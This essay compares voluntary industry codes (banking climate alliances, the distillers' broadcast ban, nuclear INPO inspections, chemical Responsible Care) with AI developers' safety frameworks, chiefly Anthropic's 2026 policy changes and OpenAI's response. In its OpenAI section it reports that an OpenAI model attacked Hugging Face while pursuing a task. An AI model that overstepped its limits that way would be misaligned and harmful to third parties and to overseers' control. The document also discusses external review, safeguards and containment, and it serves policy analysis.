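The petrol chains in Perth never wrote down their Thursday rule, which worked at their customers' expense. Firms in other industries have written codes that restrain them for the public's benefit, which makes those codes a closer match for the promises of AI developers. This section covers five such codes. Two bind banks, one kept liquor advertising off the air, and nuclear operators and chemical makers each wrote one after a disaster. For each code, we ask who started it, what kept it going, and what happened when a leading firm left or broke it.

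### Six American banks leave a climate alliance

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. According to e-mc2.gr's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Pauses as Future Hangs on Upcoming Vote* (2025), the alliance began with 43 members in 2021, and Mark Carney, later Canada's prime minister, helped establish it. No single bank went first. The alliance was part of the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, and its membership peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

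After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan followed in the first week of January 2025. Departures were then concentrated in the United States (Bloomberg, 2025, *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA*). The alliance issued more flexible guidance in April (Argus Media, 2025, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*), but HSBC and Barclays had also left by the end of the summer. On 27 August the alliance suspended its work (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *Zeroing Out*), and its steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with a set of published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The alliance closed on 3 October.

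The weaker rules cannot explain the American exits, which came three months earlier. If the British banks HSBC and Barclays had found the targets too expensive, looser guidance should have made them more willing to stay. Their departure suggests that membership itself had become the problem, although looser rules may also have made membership less attractive to banks that wanted to look strict.

Membership had become riskier. Some US lawmakers alleged that it breached antitrust law, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports. A bank can answer that charge by leaving the group and keeping its own target. Citi announced its exit and repeated its commitment to net zero in a statement quoted in ESG Today's *Citi, BofA Join Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo*. A promise about 2050 is easy to repeat, however, so the statement is weak evidence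 about Citi's lending.

The American banks' departure may itself have done some damage. Suppose membership is worth 10 to any bank while the large American banks belong, and 7 after they leave, because the alliance then has less influence. Suppose also that the political harm from membership is 12 for an American bank, 8 for a British bank with a large American business, and 3 for a Nordic bank. The American banks leave because 12 is more than 10. The British banks would have stayed if the Americans had, but now they leave too, because 8 is more than 7, even though no bank has changed its opinion of any other bank's type. Only the Nordic bank stays.

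The exits would come in the same order if the value of membership stayed at 10 and the political harm to British banks rose from 8 to 11 during the year. We therefore cannot infer from the order how much the loss of the leaders mattered. But the first exits came straight after the election and almost all in one country, which suggests that politics started the collapse.

Like the Nordic bank in the example, some banks with less exposure to Washington had stated commitments that did not depend on JPMorgan's. The Nordic bank Nordea said when the vote began that it would keep its targets and stay committed to net zero. After the closure, Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts* reported similar statements from members in that region, and the Malaysian bank CIMB said it would keep updating the alliance's guidance.

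### A banking code that lost a founder

Four of the six American banks had already left an older code, the Equator Principles, which the banking industry set up in 2003 to help lenders assess and manage the harm that large infrastructure and industrial projects may cause to the environment and to local people. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported the four departures in March 2024 in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*. Citi had called itself a "founding signatory" in earlier reports, according to Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024).

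These exits came eight months before Trump's victory, so the election cannot have caused them, though other financial companies had already begun to leave environmental initiatives. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* links the exits to changes in the organisation's governance and in its rules for signatories. All four banks said that the principles would continue to inform their decisions, which is a weaker promise than a signatory's because a bank can consider a standard and still finance a project that fails it.

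The Equator Principles continued after the four banks left, with Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada still listed as signatories. So a code can lose a founder and three other very large members without ending at once. The NZBA lost the same four banks and closed within ten months. But it also lost other large members, and it required more of its members because its target covered a bank's loans and investments in general, while the Equator Principles apply to financing for particular projects.

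We do not know whether the remaining signatories have kept to the code since 2024. A list of signatories shows which banks have promised to examine a dam or a pipeline before they finance it, but not how carefully they do it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the projects financed before and after March 2024, both by the remaining signatories and by the four banks that left. If standards slipped only at the banks that left, membership was helping to maintain standards. If they slipped at all the banks, the departures may have weakened the norm, or the same pressures may have affected every bank.

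### Sixty years without liquor on the radio

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, and gave up both bans in 1996. Nobody seems to have recorded which firm proposed the first ban. A spokeswoman for the trade body, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* that distillers had only recently got their licences back after Prohibition and offered the radio ban as a peace gesture. When television arrived, they treated it as "radio with pictures".

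The distillers did not have to trust one another much, because they could see if a rival broke the ban by running a commercial. In the 1950s, Congress considered bills to outlaw liquor advertising on the air, according to the history website History Matters, and the voluntary ban helped distillers argue that no law was needed. The National Association of Broadcasters also supported the ban with its own code against such advertisements until the early 1980s, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *Will You Drink to That* (2007). The distillers' ban lasted more than a decade after the broadcasters' code ended.

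The distillers' voluntary ban on broadcast advertising was becoming more expensive to keep. Brewers and winemakers had never agreed to stay off the air, and in 1995 the beer industry spent $626 million on television advertising. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) reports that annual spirits sales fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Between 1970 and 1995 the distillers' share of the alcohol market fell from 44% to 29%, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%. The threat of legislation also weakened in May 1996, when the Supreme Court overturned Rhode Island's limits on advertising liquor prices, which made a legal ban on broadcast advertising less likely to survive in court.

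In the autumn of 1995, Seagram, one of the large distillers, decided to break the ban. It planned to begin quietly on cable and local stations. In March 1996 it advertised Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched equestrian event on cable, and in June it ran a commercial on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. President Clinton criticised the move and urged a return to the ban. The commercials stopped after a month, but Seagram started them again that autumn.

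Domecq Importers broke the ban before Seagram did. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* mentions that Domecq had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television over the years without causing much controversy. The ban survived this defection by a less prominent firm but ended within months of Seagram's. The two cases don't isolate the effect of a leader's defection, because Seagram's was also much more conspicuous and came when many distillers already wanted to be free of the ban. Brown-Forman, the maker of Jack Daniel's, and IDV, the maker of Smirnoff, said they leaned towards ending it.

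Two other distillers soon followed Seagram onto the air or prepared to, and nobody punished any of the three. The only obvious way for rivals to retaliate was to advertise too, which many of them wanted to do anyway. On 7 November 1996 the eight members of DISCUS's policy board, who represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to end the ban. According to Associated Press' *Liquor Industry Falls Off Wagon*, they wanted the same freedom to advertise as brewers and winemakers.

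By 1996 the distillers seem to have believed that they would all do better if they all advertised, because they could win back customers from beer. If so, the payoff from mutual defection had risen above that from mutual cooperation, and they were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. No reputation could have made them want to keep a rule that each thought was hurting the whole group. The same could happen to AI developers if a safeguard drove their customers to firms that had never adopted it.

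Liquor commercials did not reach network television at once, because ABC, CBS and Fox announced that they would refuse them and NBC advised its stations to do the same. NBC then aired a Smirnoff advertisement in December 2001, but gave up three months later, after the commerce committees of both houses of Congress asked it to reconsider or face hearings (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*, 2002). Local stations were more willing, and by April 1998 Seagram's commercials had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

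The industry also continued to regulate itself. DISCUS replaced the ban with 26 guidelines, mentioned in the Congressional Research Service's *Prohibiting Television Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages*. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices* (2023) tells members to do their best to place advertisements where at least 73.8% of the expected audience is 21 or older. This rule restricts members much less than a ban, and outsiders need audience figures to check compliance.

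### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they did so on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter. INPO's founding chairman said the accident had taught the operators that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". An accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

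INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other operators to inspect every American plant about once every two years. By the time World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* appeared, some 13,000 experts had taken part. Chief executives hear the findings in person. INPO gives each plant a grade and keeps its reports confidential, according to slides from a talk at CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. If a plant does badly, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of management or even a shutdown. (Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to an AI developer, would be in a similar position if they had comparable powers.)

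A poor grade also affects a plant's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear liability law, the plants in effect insure one another. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a strong critic of the federal regulator, but the incentive is plausible, since operators who share the cost of an accident have good reason to care how carefully the others work.

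A higher premium hurts only the careless operator, whereas dropping one's own safeguards in retaliation hurts others too. Suppose an operator saves 2 a year by neglecting maintenance, and inspectors come every second year and notice the neglect four times in five. The operator saves 4 between visits, so a penalty F will deter it if 0.8F > 4, that is, if F > 5. The operator only needs to expect the inspectors to come and the penalty to follow, and does not need to admire a leader or form any view of the other operators' types.

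The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry gave INPO ample authority to pressure individual members, but the NRC has the legal duty to check that each plant complies with federal rules. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

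INPO's history includes no departure by a leading operator. The closest event came in its first five years, when some members challenged the organisation. Senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. INPO was still active in 2026, when it and the NRC published *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, a joint account of nuclear safety.

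Rees judges INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the organization. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the credit INPO deserves, because it inspects every American plant and they have no similar plants outside the program to compare. King and Lenox also point out that INPO had an easier task than most trade bodies, because it had few members and regulation limited the competition between them. An operator therefore gained less by cutting corners than a firm that could use the savings to take a rival's customers.

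### A chemical code without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required its members to participate. Large, well-known companies joined most readily. King and Lenox reason that a firm like DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it would take part even if others did not do their share.

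Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a firm to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. When King and Lenox studied the association, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

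To see whether this worked, King and Lenox collected emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Members polluted more than similar non-members at the start, and they did not improve faster. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was not significant in models that compared each firm or plant with itself over time, so the evidence for it is weak.

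The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

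The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that participation prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched participating plants with similar ones outside the programme, put the figure at only 0.66 accidents. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion can quickly disgrace the whole industry, which routine emissions rarely do.

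Responsible Care also seems to have limited the damage that one firm's accident did to other firms' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied 92 accidents and 735 chemical firms between 1980 and 2000, measuring how share prices moved in the five days after an accident at another company. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible afterwards. They found no significant evidence that the loss shrank simply because investors forgot Bhopal over time.

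The improvement came because accidents at member firms no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much. Non-members benefited as much as members did. Barnett and King think the reason was communication, since members opened their plants to visitors, talked to local officials and responded together when something went wrong. Firms kept up a programme that protected the industry's reputation with outsiders, even though non-members could benefit without joining and members were not cutting their pollution any faster. A code may last only because it protects this reputation, so its survival is poor evidence that its members are careful.

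King and Lenox proposed that informed outsiders check members and impose sanctions. The association later made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article published by his own school, the Tuck School of Business, King writes that, according to a federal report, their research directly helped the programme improve.

Two studies found no statistically significant average effect from the new audits, though this doesn't rule out a small one. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the audits began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,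 made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

One likely reason is that an auditor can confirm that a firm has a waste-reduction programme even if the firm produces as much waste as before. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, judge how well a plant performs, and a bad result has consequences for its managers. Outside inspection does little if inspectors check the wrong thing or if failing has no consequences.

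Responsible Care has run for more than 35 years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports nearly 1,200 plants under outside audit and a 14% fall in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017. These are the trade body's own figures, and they don't compare members with non-members. King and Lenox did make that comparison, and their results were awkward for the industry.

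### Comparing the five codes

| Code | Who started it | What kept it going | Leading firm's exit or breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 43 members, with a UN body and Mark Carney | Shared guidance and probably outside standing, while politics allowed | Six large US banks left around the end of 2024 | Closed in October 2025 |
| Equator Principles | Banks, including Citi | A common standard for project finance | Citi and three other large US banks left by March 2024 | Continued without them; effect on conduct unknown |
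| Distillers' broadcast ban | Distillers, after Prohibition | Easy detection, fear of legislation and broadcasters' own rules | Seagram broke it in 1996 | Trade body ended it within months and wrote weaker rules |
| INPO | Nuclear operators, after Three Mile Island | Inspection, insurance and a federal regulator | None recorded; some members challenged it early on | Gained authority and was still active in 2026 |
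| Responsible Care | Chemical trade body, after Bhopal | Condition of membership; protection of the industry's name | None recorded | Still running, with mixed effects on conduct |

Not all of these codes needed a founder to keep them going by its own example. Two of the three codes that survived beyond the period these histories cover had an organisation with staff who could revise the rules and deal with members who fell behind. This fits Keohane's argument that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. But an organisation was not enough to save the NZBA, which had a steering group, published guidance and UN backing.

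Political pressure worked only when politicians could make a credible threat. Clinton wanted the distillers to keep their ban, but they dropped it because a law was unlikely. Two congressional committees later made NBC back down by threatening hearings. American lawmakers alleged antitrust violations and wanted the banks to leave the NZBA, and the largest ones did. A government can therefore destroy a voluntary code as well as support it, and antitrust law is a particular danger because it targets the agreement between firms.

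Case histories are good at showing the order of events. The guidance was weakened after the first NZBA exits, so that cannot have caused them, and the distillers had lost enthusiasm for their ban before Seagram broke it. Case histories can also show who was able to punish a defector. INPO could go to a company's board, while the other distillers could respond to Seagram only by doing what they already wanted to do.

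The effect of reputation is much harder to isolate in these cases. Both codes that collapsed did so after leading members had left or broken them, but the other members may not have been relying on those leaders, because whatever drives a leading firm out usually affects its rivals too. Suppose we think it equally likely that followers do or do not depend on the leader's reputation. If they do, we expect a code to collapse 80% of the time after a leading firm defects. If they do not, we still expect it to collapse 70% of the time, because the other firms face the same pressures. The probability of the two collapses and one survival we have seen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128, under the first theory and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147, under the second. Our confidence in the first theory therefore falls only from 50% to 47%.

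More cases of the same kind would not help much. The ones we have are a biased sample, because historians rarely study codes that failed in their first year or small codes that firms quietly stopped following. The histories also contain no regular measurements of what members believed about one another, so we have to infer those beliefs from what the firms did.

Internal documents would be more informative. Seagram's staff wrote a 27-page memorandum in 1995 about advertising on television and radio. In Cato's account, they weighed the price of air time, the long decline in sales and the risk that stations would refuse the commercials, all of which concern payoffs. Similar papers from HSBC or Barclays could show whether their directors worried about what JPMorgan's exit revealed about other banks, or only about their own business in the United States.

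## Safety frameworks at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Firms rarely explain at length why they loosened a voluntary code, but Anthropic did when it weakened its safety framework in February 2026. It also lists every version of the policy online with the date it took effect, so we can compare its promises before and after the change and see what a close rival did in the meantime.

### How the norm spread

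In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release. That September Anthropic went further and published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a series of if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood the risks better.

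OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had a framework.

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs. The timing supports this for OpenAI, which followed within three months. Anthropic's influence on the companies that came later is less clear, because many of them had made a promise to governments in Seoul and might have kept it without Anthropic's example. But they still had to decide what a framework should contain, and Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, report that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.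 Anthropic seems to have supplied a template, much as BP supplied a day and a price, while governments supplied some of the pressure to adopt a framework.

### A race that runs on outside standing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "race to the top" for the way a careful firm can improve its rivals' practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works with recruits. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The effect is strongest when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, though Amodei thinks it also works to some extent when Anthropic is behind.

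This mechanism depends on outside standing, so rivals don't need to trust Anthropic or have any view of its type. Suppose a safeguard costs a rival 20 a year to introduce and run. Without it, the rival loses eight recruits a year to Anthropic, each worth 3. That is a loss of 24, so the rival adopts the safeguard. If Anthropic then drops the safeguard and no other firm has it, recruits who care about it can't find it elsewhere, and the rival can drop it too. If a third firm keeps the safeguard, those recruits will go there instead and the pressure will continue.

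A weaker reputation among outsiders could also do damage even if Anthropic kept the safeguard. Suppose recruits come to doubt its promises, and only four a year still choose it for its safety practices. The rival now loses 12 a year by going without the safeguard, which is less than the 20 it would cost to adopt, so it would no longer adopt it. But a rival that adopted it earlier has already paid to build it, and will keep it if running it costs only 5 a year. Under these assumptions, a leader needs a stronger reputation to get rivals to adopt a practice than to get them to keep it.

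The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the effect on recruits is real, but suggests that some of them may name a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care. His more serious objection is that a company that has to stay near the front to raise its rivals' safety standards also spurs them to build more powerful models, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify this. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

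### How well Anthropic kept its own rules

After the first year of the policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late, changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and in one area used tests not designed to show the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the old schedule led to rushed work. That may well be right, but a firm that only wanted an easier rule could have given the same explanation.

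A company that reports its own lapses shows some candour, but we can't tell from its reports what an outside auditor would have found. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review will cover procedures but not results, which was also the weakness of the chemical industry's audits.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an INPO inspection, although it carries no penalty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review,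 and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, omitted this commitment.

Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that AI developers face a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all of them do. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

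The two-firm game gives this argument some support, since a rival can exploit a firm that cooperates unconditionally. But this does not mean Anthropic should have stopped going first, because a firm playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its rival's previous move.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but expected later levels to be much harder. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not yet possible and would probably require government help.

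The evidence of danger had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Without clearer evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

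Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The two differ much more for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe, and that not even the developer's chief executive could get around the controls. Anthropic itself promises only to do ambitious security research, record all critical development work and scan the records for threats, test its models' alignment, and report on its progress.

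Anthropic also sets public goals, which it grades itself and does not treat as hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the company's case about misaligned models into eight claims and lists several ways that case might be wrong.

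### Three promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic lists the commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Closest strategy in a repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Cooperate while no rival is close enough to exploit it |
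| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary | Cooperate once all the others do |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | Copy improvements that cost little |

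Suppose Anthropic has a six-month lead and needs four months to make its safety argument. It delays for four months and still releases its model two months ahead. If it needs nine months, its promise to delay ends after about six, when a rival catches up, even if the rival has not been careful. The promise therefore commits Anthropic to using its lead for safety but not to falling behind.

The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are careful, so a single careless or secretive developer is enough to prevent it from applying. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all five can is 59%. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about only 80% of the careful ones, each competitor meets the condition only 72% of the time,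 and the chance that the commitment applies falls to 19%.

Williams and Freund notice that the starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In the two-firm game, the old rule resembles tit-for-tat, and the new one resembles tit-for-tat with an opening defection. If both firms follow the new rule, neither ever cooperates, although each would do so as soon as the other did.

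Another firm would then have to go first. It would earn 0 a round until its cautious rival was convinced, and 3 a round afterwards. At δ = 0.8, going first is worth 12 if the rival follows after one round, 6.1 after four and 4.9 after five. Permanent defection is worth 5, so going first is better only if the rival follows within four rounds. Firms can shorten the wait by making their safeguards easy to verify. Anthropic makes a similar point in the appendix, where it hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" that they prioritise safety.

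This comparison applies only to expensive future safeguards, so it makes Anthropic look more passive than it is. The company's existing protections do not depend on anyone else's, and since version 3.1 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause even when none of the three situations applies. But Anthropic no longer promises to go first when doing so would burden it most.

The promise to copy better safeguards is the easiest to trigger, because only one competitor has to adopt a better safeguard. Any developer can therefore take the lead for a while, with less strategic risk if it knows that Anthropic will try to follow. It may also gain less from leading. The race to the top works because one firm is visibly better than the rest, and that advantage is short-lived if recruits can soon find the same safeguard at Anthropic.

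None of the three commitments includes a punishment. A rival that weakened its safeguards would lose whatever extra caution Anthropic might have shown, but Anthropic would not drop the protections it already has. This is sensible because retaliation would endanger the public, but it means the appendix does little to deter defection. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation applies, and it admits it will often lack the information to be sure. Rivals and the public have to trust its judgement, so its reputation matters even for promises that depend on what others do.

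### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

Anthropic originally counted a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It has since revised this definition twice. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means achieving two years of normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and doubled progress would make it grow about 81-fold.

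Evaluators find this threshold hard to apply even with unusually good access. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private Risk Report imply a 1.97-fold acceleration in progress. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Competitors see much less than METR did, so they would find it harder still to tell whether Anthropic had broken a promise that depends on this threshold.

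On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

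The appendix may therefore soon have its first real test. Anthropic has promised that if it expects to build a highly capable model before anyone else, it will delay as long as its lead allows. If it expects several companies to build one at about the same time, it has to judge whether all the others are careful. Anthropic was still working out the implications in November. It was also considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

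The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei described as a proactive step. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

### What OpenAI did before and after the change

If followers depended on Anthropic's reputation, we would expect them to have weakened their own frameworks after February 2026. OpenAI is the most informative rival to examine because it was among the first to follow Anthropic and its later changes are well documented.

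| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Publishes its first policy, which it may loosen only in an "extreme emergency" | Publishes its first framework |
| October 2024 | May lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches a threshold without equivalent ones | |
| April 2025 | | May adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
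| February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause and adds three competitor-contingent commitments | |
| May 2026 | | Keeps its framework and adds a separate one for legal requirements |
| August 2026 | Publishes a new Risk Report | Pauses some work, tightens its safeguards and starts to revise its framework |

Ten months before Anthropic's change, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made the company's safeguards depend on its competitors. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed before adjusting its safeguards, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. They could have made the same objection to Anthropic's escape clause, which was six months older. Both clauses predate Anthropic's loss of trust in 2026, so neither can have been a reaction to it.

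After February, OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in giving up its main promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Then one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and isolated its models more strictly. It also paused internal work on Astra, a model close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

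OpenAI paused within six months of Anthropic dropping its own promise to pause. This counts against the idea that OpenAI was careful only because it believed in Anthropic. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act, since the accident had happened under its supervision and its reputation was at risk. Its record that summer was mixed, however. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

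Anthropic's change is a better test than most of the industry codes because the company damaged its reputation while leaving its existing safeguards in place, whereas Seagram lost its standing as a loyal member of the liquor ban by breaking it. But OpenAI's response is limited evidence. OpenAI took 16 months to produce the second version of its framework, so it is not very surprising that it went six months without releasing a weaker one. It is also only one of 11 followers, and a smaller developer that relied more on Anthropic's example might behave differently.

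We also do not know whether OpenAI's opinion of Anthropic changed. OpenAI's managers could read the escape clause and may never have expected Anthropic to pause. If their estimate of the chance of a pause fell from 10% before February to 5% afterwards, they had little reason to change their own plans.

### Lost trust and honest promises

Outsiders seem to have been more surprised. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future coordination harder among developers and between developers and governments. He reports that some observers now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. He credits Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promise, but thinks it should still bear the consequences. In a second essay on version 3.0, he describes the new policy as a plan of action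 rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

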